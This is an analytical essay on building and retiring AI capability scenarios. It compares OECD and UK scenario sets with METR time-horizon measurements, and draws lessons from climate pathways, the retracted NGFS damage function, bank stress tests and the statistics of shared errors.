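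AI progress may matter more than the calculation suggests, because the scenarios describe 2030 while the most striking forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who accept the slow scenario can still disagree about AI progress between 2030 and 2050, and about adoption, which the scenarios leave open. The calculation counts both as disagreement within a scenario. Scenarios that specified AI capability up to 2050 and the speed of adoption would probably account for a larger share of the variance.

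The 5.2% also applies only to economic outcomes. Hospital losses from cyberattacks, for example, depend heavily on how soon downloadable models catch up, and nobody has measured how much experts would still disagree about those losses if they all assumed the same delay.

### Does the survey pass the test?

The survey resembles a climate model comparison in that hundreds of people worked through the same scenarios, much as climate models are run on the same emissions, so a reader can compare the answers. But a single team chose the questions, recruited the participants and processed the results, so any misleading question would have misled every participant. A climate modelling centre also contributes a model that other researchers can examine and run again, whereas a forecaster contributes a number and some written reasons.

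The paper compares its results with those of LEAP, a three-year panel of experts. This is a useful check, but the Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, so the check doesn't come from an independent team.

A reader could try to combine the survey with work based on another scenario set. In the survey's moderate scenario, AI can handle almost all five-day programming jobs, or about 40 hours of work. In the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, the 50% time horizon for software is 585 hours, and the S-shaped curve from the hospital example gives a success rate of 83% to 91% on a 40-hour job. In Progress Slows, the horizon is 58 hours and the rate is 56% to 58%. For programming, the moderate scenario is therefore much closer to Progress Continues.

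Anyone who presents the economists' 57.0% participation rate and the hospital losses for Progress Continues as features of one future would be relying on a match that covers only programming. The moderate scenario also has robots that wash dishes as fast as people and taxis that drive themselves wherever a human could, and the OECD's indicators don't show whether AI in Progress Continues can do either.

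The slow scenario has a different problem, which is that AI may already meet its programming requirement. Doing half of all one-day programming jobs corresponds roughly to a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and the Government Office for Science reports 12 hours for February 2026, the month the survey closed. METR's tests don't show whether AI does freelance work as cheaply as a person, so the requirement may not have been met, but a team that reused the scenario today would need to check.

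## What justifies a scenario set: probability, plausibility or range?

AI may already have overtaken the slow scenario in the economists' survey. Whether that makes it a poor scenario depends on what its producer claimed for it. Producers have appealed to three standards. *Probability* requires each scenario to be likely enough to affect a decision. *Plausibility* requires each scenario to be possible and internally consistent. *Range* requires the set as a whole to span the outcomes that users should prepare for.

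These standards conflict, because a set that spans the range must include both ends, which are usually its least likely futures. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept this for the newest climate scenarios, and expect people to judge the High and Very Low scenarios less likely than those in between.

Probability is also hard to apply to a detailed story. Suppose a scenario has ten features, and each has an 80% chance of occurring if the previous ones do. The chance of all ten occurring is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A probability therefore has to apply to the group of similar futures that the scenario represents, and the producer has to explain which futures that group includes.

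Calling a scenario plausible usually implies a judgement about its probability, even when no probability is stated. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible". They give no number for this threshold and describe the judgement as subjective. Hobbs and colleagues keep every OECD scenario that the evidence is too weak to rule out. This test is lenient because more scenarios pass when less is known about AI progress.

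### Why the AI producers give no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues leave out probabilities because they think nobody can estimate them accurately. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions for 2030 and disagreed widely. The four scenarios also omit some courses that AI could take, such as rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

The Government Office for Science gives a more principled reason. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. Scenarios can still help officials find policies that work in very different futures. If a policy works well in all five scenarios, officials don't need to know which scenario is most likely.

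This reasoning doesn't help with a policy that works in some scenarios and fails in others, like the identity checks in the hospital example.

Both documents also contain judgements about likelihood. The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, and regarded the other two only as possible. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete. A reader can infer that the office considers Open Frontier less likely than some of the other scenarios, but not how much less likely.

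### The argument of 2001

Climate researchers had this dispute after the IPCC published emissions scenarios in 2000 without assigning them probabilities. The panel combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers can't judge how seriously to take the top of such a range without some idea of how likely it is. He argued that if experts declined to estimate the likelihood, people who knew less would do it instead, and many would treat all the scenarios as equally likely.

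Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). Natural scientists can estimate probabilities from repeated observations, but the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that if experts invented probabilities, the precise numbers would hide this uncertainty.

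Some researchers soon assigned the missing probabilities. In *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* (2001), Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming without climate policy would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C.

If scenarios are weighted equally, the probability of each depends on how many are in the set. Accelerating progress gets a 25% chance in the OECD's set of four, and Take-Off gets 20% in the British set of five. If the Government Office for Science had left out Open Frontier, Take-Off's chance would have been 25%, without any new evidence about AI. In the hospital example, equal weights for slow and fast progress give an expected saving of $0.9 billion, the same as the cost of the checks, so they don't help the minister decide whether to require them.

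Users can also assign a scenario zero probability by leaving it out. A case study in the Government Office for Science's 2026 report gives an example. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to test its strategy for AI in health and care, and it took highly capable AI as given. It dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended those three further into the future.

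The department reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the important question was how Britain would deploy it. This may be sensible over a longer period, when high capability is more likely. But a hospital plan that relies on savings from AI could fail because AI improves slowly, and the department's exercise can't reveal that.

Schneider seems to have been right that refusing to give probabilities leaves users to judge likelihood themselves, and they may not notice that they are doing so. Grübler and Nakicenovic had a good reason not to give each scenario a single official probability, because users could mistake it for a measurement and ignore all but the most likely future. These positions are compatible if the people who write the scenarios don't also estimate their probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave likelihood to other researchers, and the economists' survey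 shows that forecasters can estimate it for AI scenarios. A producer could publish several groups' estimates next to its scenarios and leave the differences visible.

The OECD's classes would need clearer boundaries first, and the overlapping British scenarios would not allow it at all.

### How a high-end scenario became business as usual

RCP8.5, the highest of the four climate pathways, is an example of a scenario whose users forgot which standard it was meant to meet. Range justified its place in the set, since about nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions.

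But RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so researchers had to use it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Many labelled it "business as usual", and readers then mistook an extreme case for the expected one.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this practice in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. Meanwhile, clean energy was becoming cheaper and coal use had stopped growing quickly. Hausfather and Peters estimated that the policies of the time would lead to roughly 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

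The label matters most when a study estimates the benefit of a policy. A policy that limits warming to 2°C prevents about three degrees of warming if the baseline is RCP8.5, but only one degree if the baseline is the course the world was already on.

Hausfather and Peters recommended that researchers keep the scenario but call it an unlikely worst case and use more plausible scenarios beside it. They also acknowledged that warming soils and forests might release more carbon than expected, which could push concentrations higher than emissions alone would.

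Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They added up emissions from 2005 to 2020 and found that RCP8.5 came within 1% of the historical total, closer than any other pathway. They also considered it the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. In their view, someone planning a bridge or a mortgage portfolio for the next 30 years has good reason to use it, even if its emissions in 2100 turn out too high.

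Their historical comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the second-closest pathway was RCP2.6, the lowest of the four, which fell short of the total by only 7.4%. When the highest and lowest scenarios both come close, the comparison is little help in telling which one the world is following. Hausfather and Peters also replied that the match depended on uncertain land-use emissions, and that energy projections for the coming decades had fossil-fuel emissions well below those of RCP8.5.

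The defence of RCP8.5 is stronger for short-term studies, because a scenario that is useful for 2040 can be misleading for 2100. Neither side's evidence settles whether it is a good scenario unless the date and purpose are specified.

Van Vuuren and colleagues largely accept the criticism in the 2026 climate design. Citing Hausfather and Peters, they call the highest emissions of the previous round implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. In their new set, emissions in 2100 are at most about a third above today's level.

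The designers still wanted a high scenario so that researchers could study extreme weather, the limits of adaptation and possible tipping points. Their High scenario requires countries to roll back climate policy and turn inward, and renewable energy to stop getting cheaper. In this scenario, the world burns more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain but less than estimates of all the fuel underground. The designers state that the High scenario is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios, and they warn against treating the Medium scenario as the most likely.

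The low end of the range also changed. Many low-emission trajectories from the previous round no longer match what has happened since 2020, so the designers started again from recent data.

AI scenarios could easily acquire a similar label. "Progress Continues" sounds like the default, but its meaning depends on which measured trend continues. The OECD assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found about the same rate for 2019 to 2025, but a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those faster rates, AI would reach the scenario's 24-day tasks in September 2028 or October 2027 instead of mid-2030.

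### Has AI already overtaken "Progress Stalls"?

Progress Stalls limits the 50% time horizon for software in 2030 to 274 minutes, twice the 137 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and in January 2026 METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. So a system from 2025 seems to have passed the limit for 2030.

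The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, because METR expanded its test suite in between, from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours more than doubled, from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the old suite to 214 on the expanded one, although the model hadn't changed. A fair comparison has to double the 214 minutes rather than the 138.

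| Test | GPT-5, minutes | Limit in Progress Stalls, minutes | Claude Opus 4.5, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, 50% success | 138 | 276 | 289 |
| New tasks, 50% success | 214 | 428 | 320 |
| Old tasks, 80% success | 26 | 52 | 27 |

Claude Opus 4.5 is slightly above the limit on the old tasks and well below it on the new ones. Its time horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, hardly an improvement on GPT-5. That figure comes from METR's first announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, which explains that the model's success rate falls only gradually as tasks get longer. This model alone therefore didn't refute the scenario.

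METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) challenges the Progress Stalls scenario more seriously. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 3.4 times GPT-5's result on the new tasks, whereas the scenario allows a factor of two. It also implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, more than twice GPT-5's 26 minutes, although the tasks and the method changed between the two estimates.

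In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the statistical model that had inflated recent 50% horizons, which lowered them by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes this correction. GPT-5's figure of 214 minutes predates it, so its corrected value, and therefore the limit, may be somewhat lower.

Several other sources of error remain:

- About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.
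- Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve that METR fits. If all tasks shorter than 15 minutes counted as successes, the 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though that would be a better performance.
- METR estimated the human time for most of the longest tasks without measuring it. In its January suite, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. Correcting for errors in task length might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.
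- The suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

Some of these errors also affect GPT-5, so they partly cancel out in a comparison. But they matter more for Claude Opus 4.6 because it is closer to the limit of what the tasks can measure. Its horizon on the private tasks alone is 431 minutes, almost exactly the 428 minutes that Progress Stalls allows on the new suite.

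AI has probably passed the scenario's software figure, although one defensible analysis still puts Claude Opus 4.6 right at the limit. Progress could still plateau in 2027 at a higher level, as Hobbs and colleagues recognise, and METR's software tests don't address the scenario's figures for robots or driving.

The OECD's other scenarios had the same problem. The next table shows when each scenario's formula, applied from the end of October 2025, would reach the 12-hour horizon that METR reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which was available by February 2026.

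| Scenario | Starting from 137 minutes | Starting from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Slows | July 2027 | December 2026 |
| Progress Continues | March 2027 | November 2026 |
| Progress Accelerates | February 2027 | October 2026 |

Even with the starting value from the new tasks, the fastest scenario was about eight months late. Four scenarios can therefore look very different in 2030 and still all miss in the same direction within a few months, since these hardly differed at the beginning. The miss doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because a single model can be ahead of the trend and Hobbs and colleagues call their projections illustrative.

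### Where should the lowest scenario be?

The OECD set, unlike the British one, allows for a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues note that technical limits or a collapse in investment could cause one, and some of their experts considered this plausible.

In the Government Office for Science's two lowest scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. By then, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where computers can check the results. The office points out that companies could still get more out of existing AI by building it into better products.

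The office published its set in June 2026, eight months after the OECD stopped collecting evidence. Some of the disagreement therefore probably reflects newer information, including METR's 12-hour result and what the office calls early signs of tasks lasting weeks. But rapid progress up to June 2026 doesn't prove that progress will stay rapid until 2028.

One of the office's main findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The office built this increase into its capability scale, so the finding can't come from comparing the five scenarios and needs evidence from outside them.

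The missing plateau matters little to a team that plans against cyberattacks, because the omission only makes its plans more cautious. It could matter more to a finance ministry. The office expects gains from AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth, and a budget that depends on those gains needs to be tested against a scenario in which they don't arrive. Slow Burn comes closest, with little economic benefit and a fall in AI company valuations in 2028, but its AI still improves considerably first.

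Neither set now describes a world in which progress stops at roughly the level of early 2026, when AI could complete software tasks of 12 to 24 hours. The OECD's plateau scenario, Progress Stalls, is probably now too low to be possible, and the lowest British scenarios start well above that level. A producer could fill the gap by moving Progress Stalls up to the level of early 2026. It would then be much closer to Progress Slows, which reaches 58 hours in 2030, so the producer would probably have to move that scenario too.

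### Plausible, consequential and demanding

Sarma and colleagues propose a different standard in their report for RAND. They argue that planners should choose scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation", especially ones nobody has prepared for, instead of debating exact probabilities. The United States plans for a conflict over Taiwan and for terrorist attacks on the scale of 9/11 even if officials consider them unlikely. They recommend planning for very capable AI in the same way, including the possibility that it arrives within a few years.

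This is good advice for contingency planning. It stops planners from ignoring a severe scenario merely because they can't agree on its probability, and it counters the habit of preparing only for comfortable futures. It also focuses effort on scenarios where preparation would make a difference, which a set chosen only for range may not do.

Choosing scenarios for their severity has three weaknesses as a rule for a shared set. Scenarios chosen this way, such as emergency planners' reasonable worst case, are useless for estimating average losses. The choice also depends on the user, because a scenario that demands a lot of preparation from a hospital may demand none from a central bank. And the rule doesn't remove the need for probabilities, because a government that can afford to prepare for only two of ten serious scenarios has to consider which ones are more likely.

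Sarma and colleagues add that tools for difficult scenarios often work in easier ones. Backup systems in hospitals, for example, help whether an attack is large or small. This is less true if AI progress plateaus. A plateau may reduce the dangers from powerful AI, but it could also make AI shares collapse, and preparations for powerful AI do little to protect pension funds from that.

The recommendation relies mainly on an analogy with defence planning, not on a test of which scenario sets led to better decisions. It makes most sense as a rule for adding stress tests to a common set of scenarios. The common set still needs to cover a range of futures, including uneventful ones, and to give some indication of how likely its scenarios are.

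### What to publish, and when to retire a scenario

A producer can make its choices open to challenge by publishing the evidence for each one.

| Choice | What the producer should publish |
|---|---|
| Including a scenario | Arguments for and against it, and the group of futures it represents |
| Lowest and highest scenarios | Why the set goes no further, and the most credible future just outside it |
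| Probabilities | Estimates from several outside groups, or the reason for having none |
| Measured values | Version of the test, success rate, margin of error and the AI system used as a reference |
| Name | Whether the scenario is a reference case or a stress test, and which studies should not use it |

The one-page specification proposed earlier would expire when a measured value left its range. This rule needs more detail because, in the case of Progress Stalls, Claude Opus 4.5 was above the limit on one test and below it on another. A better rule would compare the new AI system with the reference system on the same tasks and retire the scenario only if the result held under the main alternative analyses and a second system showed the same result.

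Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6 would have triggered a review but would not have retired Progress Stalls by itself, because its result on private tasks was so close to the limit. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar review of slow scenarios when AI completes multi-week software projects without help, and when more than half of AI research is automated. They also warn that annual reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

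Slow and fast scenarios need different rules for retirement. A producer can retire a plateau scenario as soon as AI clearly passes the plateau, because the best systems rarely become less capable. A fast scenario can still come true after a slow start, so the producer can retire it only when too little time remains for AI to catch up. For example, going from a 12-hour horizon to one month takes about 5.9 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the fastest rate METR has reported for a recent period, that would take a little over 17 months. If the horizon were still 12 hours in late January 2029, AI could not reach one month by mid-2030 without beating that rate, and the producer could retire Progress Accelerates.

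A retired scenario should remain available, with the date and reason for its retirement, so that readers can interpret older studies. New studies could use it for a stated purpose, but not to describe where the world is heading. For example, climate researchers might still use RCP8.5 to examine how a model responds to very strong warming.

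## What errors spread when every study uses the same scenarios?

Every study that uses a faulty scenario repeats its error, and the studies may agree closely because they are all wrong in the same way. The scenario's producer can retire it only after somebody notices the fault.

### How much is agreement worth?

In an invented example, 16 teams estimate one country's hospital losses from AI-enabled attacks in 2030. Their shared scenario may get the course of AI wrong, which adds an error with a standard deviation of $3 billion. Each team's own data and methods add a separate error with a standard deviation of $4 billion. If the two errors are unrelated, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the error in a single estimate has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = $5 billion.

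If each team had its own scenario and all the errors were independent, averaging the 16 estimates would divide the error by √16, to $1.25 billion. When the teams share a scenario, averaging reduces only the second part:

error of the average = √(3² + 4² ÷ 16) = √10, or about $3.2 billion

| Number of studies | Error with a shared scenario, $ billion | Error if all errors are independent, $ billion |
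|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The 16 studies are worth 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 independent ones, and no number of further studies would bring the total to three.

A reader can't detect the shared error from the results, because the 16 estimates differ only through the teams' own errors. They scatter by about $4 billion, so the textbook formula gives the error of their average as 4 ÷ √16 = $1 billion, less than a third of the real error.

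A loss estimate based on a scenario is a conditional claim, such as "if AI follows this scenario, losses will be $10 billion". An error in the scenario can't make that claim false, but it can mislead people when a minister or a journalist repeats the figure without the "if".

Comparing two policies under the same scenario can also remove the shared error, but only if the error affects both policies equally. The identity checks in the hospital example cut losses by 40% under slow progress and by 10% under fast progress, so a team using the wrong scenario would misjudge how well the checks work as well as how large the losses are.

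### Twelve terrorist attacks and three natural disasters

In the mid-2000s, the US Department of Homeland Security used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what police, firefighters and other first responders needed to be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The department listed more than 1,600 tasks the scenarios would require, picked out about 300 critical ones and grouped these into 36 capabilities.

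The skew towards terrorism that Mengesha and colleagues warn about was much smaller in this list than in the scenarios. According to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to every kind of disaster. For example, rescuing people from a collapsed building takes much the same skills whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down.

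The skew was almost entirely in prevention. All five prevention capabilities concerned terrorism, as did one protection capability. GAO explains that intelligence can stop an attack but nothing can stop a hurricane. That explanation doesn't hold for industrial accidents, which safety inspections can prevent. The scenarios left out industrial accidents and floods because officials thought the country already had well-tested responses to them.

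The scenarios probably weren't the main cause of the emphasis on terrorism either. Congress and the president had asked for that emphasis after the attacks of September 2001, and most grants to first responders already went to counterterrorism. The scenario set passed on a priority its producers already had, and made that priority look like the result of an analysis.

Some state and local officials outside the process questioned both the number of terrorist scenarios and their plausibility, and first responders asked for equipment they could also use in ordinary emergencies. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), published after Hurricane Katrina, reports that the department did not agree to shift its focus to all hazards until that year, after such complaints. The set included a major hurricane, so its gaps can't by themselves explain the failures during Katrina.

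### A damage estimate that central banks shared

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks and regulators use to test for losses. Phase V of its long-term scenarios, published on 5 November 2024, used a new *damage function*, a formula that converts changes in climate into lost economic output (NGFS, 2024). The formula came from a paper that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published in *Nature* the same year.

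According to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, the change tripled the network's estimated losses, to 15% of world output by 2050 with 2°C of warming and 30% by 2100 with 3°C.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the paper. One found that removing a single country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors, changed the results considerably. The other concerned errors shared between regions. Neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so a hundred regions provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated observations would. The paper hadn't allowed for this and may have understated its uncertainty.

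That month, the NGFS told users in a notice on its website that the paper's authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results" and that the revision still needed peer review. *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, 13 months after Phase V came out. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* says the journal considered the problems too serious for a correction. The retraction doesn't show that climate damage will be small. The authors planned to submit a new version.

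On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) asked users to take it into account when interpreting Phase V. The network said the retraction affected the long-term losses from gradual climate change and every result that combined these with the costs of climate policy. Estimates of policy costs alone were unaffected, as were the short-term scenarios and all earlier phases. The network did not issue replacement figures, but planned a new version with an updated method for the end of 2026. *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, criticised the network for not correcting the formula at once.

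Several of the best-known users were unaffected because they had run their tests earlier. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists exercises by six supervisors, none of which used Phase V. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used Phase II, Singapore's supervisor used Phase III, and those of Hong Kong and Japan used Phase IV. A bank that had promptly adopted Phase V had to decide for itself whether to keep the new loss estimates, return to the old ones or wait.

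Using several NGFS scenarios would not have exposed the error, because their long-term loss estimates relied on the same formula. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Assessing the RCP / SSP Framework for Financial Decision Making* makes a similar point about the scenarios' economic assumptions, which all come from SSP2, the middle of the five socioeconomic pathways used in climate research. A set of scenarios can therefore cover a wide range of warming but include only one view of how economies grow.

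### Banks that prepare for the same test

Bank stress tests show how shared scenarios can affect behaviour as well as estimates. Large US banks submit details of their loans to the Federal Reserve, which uses its own model to calculate how much capital each would have left after a hypothetical recession. A bank that falls below the minimum may have to stop paying dividends.

Suppose one bank lends mostly to property developers and another mostly to oil companies, and both are tested against a property crash. The first bank does badly, so it cuts its property lending and moves closer to the second bank's mix of loans. It is now safer in a property crash, but an oil slump would hurt both banks at once.

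*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2020) found that after testing began in 2011, the tested banks' portfolios became over 5% more similar on average, while those of large untested banks hardly changed. Banks with poor results cut the kinds of loans that lost most in the test. The study compared different banks' lending to the same firm to rule out lower demand from borrowers as the cause.

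Each bank's loans also became more diversified, which should make the bank safer. But the banks diversified in the same direction, so lending across the industry became more concentrated. Bräuning and Fillat warn that this may build up risks that the test's single severe scenario doesn't include, though they don't show that a crisis has become more likely.

Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj (2025) compared banks in the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023 with similar untested banks, and found that the tested banks temporarily improved their capital ratios before the tests. *Gaming the Test* (2025), the slides for the study, adds that this was most common among banks that later scored badly, and that the banks' portfolios became less similar around the tests.

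One possible reason for the difference is timing. European supervisors publish the scenario only after fixing the date for measuring banks' holdings, so a bank can't rearrange its loans to suit it. Banks did, however, adjust their models for predicting loan losses. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests and found that these model changes reduced predicted losses most for the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most.

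### Where AI studies share inputs

Both official AI scenario sets of 2026 draw on METR's time horizons, so when they agree about AI's progress on software, they don't provide two independent measurements.

Some errors in METR's figures would do little harm, even before anyone corrected them. For example, if correcting the task lengths cut the OECD's starting value by 30%, the software horizon in Progress Continues would fall from 585 to 410 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, AI would reach 585 hours less than four months later than projected. In the hospital calculation, the chance that AI completes an intrusion would fall from 65–70% to 60–64%, and the yearly loss from about $10 billion to about $9 billion.

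A mistaken belief about what the tests measure would be more serious. If AI improves much more slowly at messy work than at well-defined software tasks, studies based on either set of scenarios could overestimate AI's effects on hospitals, law firms and ministries, and comparing the two sets would not reveal the error.

Different AI studies can also involve some of the same people, as the OECD scenarios and the International AI Safety Report did. A second team that wanted ransomware estimates would probably contact many of the same cybersecurity experts that SaferAI contacted. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but readers can allow for it only if each team names the experts it consulted.

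Language models could become another common input. SaferAI's five simulated experts, all played by one model, probably make much more similar errors than five people would. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using a language model to rate government capabilities, and suggest that such raters could ease the shortage of expert time once researchers have checked them against people. If many teams used the same few models, their estimates could share an error even when their scenarios differed.

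Users may also adapt to an AI scenario as banks did to a stress test. For example, if a health ministry tested every hospital against the same ransomware attack, many hospitals might buy the backup system that performs best in that test. A flaw in that system would then expose all of them at once.

### What the remedies cost

The next table shows four remedies applied to the 16 hospital studies. The middle columns give the error of the average in billions of dollars, first if the scenario writers' errors are independent, and then if half the variance in those errors is common to all the writers, perhaps because they all rely on METR.

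| Arrangement | Independent | Half common | Comparability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared scenario | 3.2 | 3.2 | None |
| Two producers, eight studies each | 2.3 | 2.8 | 64 of the 120 pairs of studies no longer share a scenario |
| Each team adds a scenario of its own | 1.25 | 2.4 | None between common runs, almost all between the teams' own runs |
| A new scenario every year, averaged over four years | 1.8 | 2.6 | Between one year and the next |
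| Correction notices | 3.2 until someone finds the error | 3.2 until someone finds the error | Between results from before and after a correction |

The third row averages only the runs with the teams' own scenarios. The fourth assumes that the same teams redo their work each year and that each team repeats its own errors.

If all 16 teams ran scenarios from a second producer as well as the first, they would get the same reduction in error without losing any comparisons, but they would have to do twice as many runs. AI already has two public scenario producers, but a second set of scenarios helps most when it is based on different evidence. One producer could start from METR's tests and the other from the paid freelance jobs that AI systems complete.

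Each team could add a scenario of its own. This remedy looks best in the table if the errors are independent, but it loses much of its advantage when the teams share sources. The extra work may be modest. In SaferAI's ransomware case, a sixth capability level would add ten estimates to each expert's 50. But a team could choose a scenario that favors its conclusions, so it should publish the choice before it runs the analysis.

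American emergency planning moved in this direction after the 15 scenarios. WaterISAC's *Overview and Methodology for Completing 2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification* says that communities have used a standard method to identify their own threats since 2012, and that the government added standardised wording in 2018. Common wording can make results easier to compare even when the threats differ. For its national assessment, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started with 59 threats and hazards and chose nine scenarios, both natural and human-caused, according to its *National THIRA Overview and Methodology* (2020).

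Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture" in which banks copy the regulator's method and neglect their own. All American banks with more than $10 billion in assets once had to run internal stress tests, but a later reform exempted most of them, according to *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, from the trade publication Risk.net. Institutions may well drop a second analysis if nobody requires it.

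Rotating scenarios makes it harder for users to prepare for one test and neglect everything else, especially if the producer keeps the new scenario secret until users have fixed their plans. The European experience suggests that the study teams' models also need to stay fixed, or users may adjust those instead. But rotation makes it hard to tell whether a hospital has become safer or just had an easier test. A producer can limit this problem by keeping one scenario unchanged from year to year.

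Correction notices preserve the most comparability, but they don't reduce an error until someone finds it. The NGFS could tell users exactly which outputs to distrust because it knew which ones used the damage function, so a producer of AI scenarios should publish a similar list of dependencies from the start. It should also offer a temporary replacement for the faulty input. The NGFS could have issued the Phase V losses with its previous damage function, which would have let users see how much their results depended on the retracted paper.

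When METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, an AI producer could have used such a list to identify every scenario value based on the old horizons and publish a notice with the new values. A hospital team could then have rerun its calculation the same day.

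## What changes when the users of a scenario can alter the trajectory?

Even a scenario without errors can turn out wrong because people act on it. A team that studies floods under one of the climate pathways might persuade a city to raise its dykes, but it will hardly affect the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. The pathway is *exogenous* to the study, meaning that the study's users cannot change it. The users of an AI risk assessment can have more influence, because only a few companies develop the most capable AI systems. If one of them reads that its next models will help criminals hack into hospitals, it can delay those models or restrict access to them. It could also develop them faster to sell defensive tools before its rivals do. The trajectory is then *endogenous*, because the users' responses help to determine it.

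The difference from climate research is one of degree. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lists climate forecasts among the predictions that influence what they predict, because they shape policies that affect later weather. One flood study has almost no effect on emissions, but thousands of studies together may have some. Climate policy is one reason the highest emissions scenarios from the previous round now look implausible. If earlier warnings helped bring about that policy, those scenarios became implausible partly because people took them seriously.

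### How much a response can matter

The formula for the benefit of a measure, L(s) − L(s,m), assumes the measure m does not change the trajectory s. Suppose a leading AI developer introduces the identity checks from the hospital example. Without the checks, fast and slow progress are equally likely, and expected losses are $6 billion a year. With them, losses are $1.2 billion under slow progress and $9 billion under fast progress, but the checks may also change which kind of progress occurs.

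| Reaction of other developers | Chance of fast progress | Expected losses with checks, $ billion | Saving, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| They adopt checks too, which slows progress a little | 40% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| They hurry to win the developer's customers | 60% | 5.9 | 0.1 |

A shift of ten percentage points in the chance of fast progress nearly doubles the saving or nearly eliminates it, depending on the shift's direction. The two hospital studies could be free of errors and still omit this effect, because neither team asked how developers would react.

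### Three response functions

A *response function* gives the trajectory that follows once people have reacted to a published scenario. Write p for the level of AI capability in 2030 that a producer publishes, on an invented scale from 0 to 20, and R(p) for the level that AI then reaches. The simplest response function is a straight line:

R(p) = a + b × p

The slope b is how much the outcome changes for each extra point in the published level. If b is negative, a higher published level lowers the outcome, so an alarming scenario tends to be *self-defeating*. If b is positive, a higher published level raises the outcome, and the scenario is at least partly *self-fulfilling*. The only level that comes true after publication is a ÷ (1 − b), which is found by setting R(p) equal to p.

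| Response function | Level that confirms itself | Published levels if the producer always switches to the last outcome |
|---|---|---|
| R = 10 − 0.5p | 6.67 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.88 ... |
| R = 4 + 0.6p | 10 | 5, 7, 8.2, 8.92, 9.35 ... |
| R = 20 − 1.5p | 8 | 9, 6.5, 10.25, 4.63, 13.06 ... |

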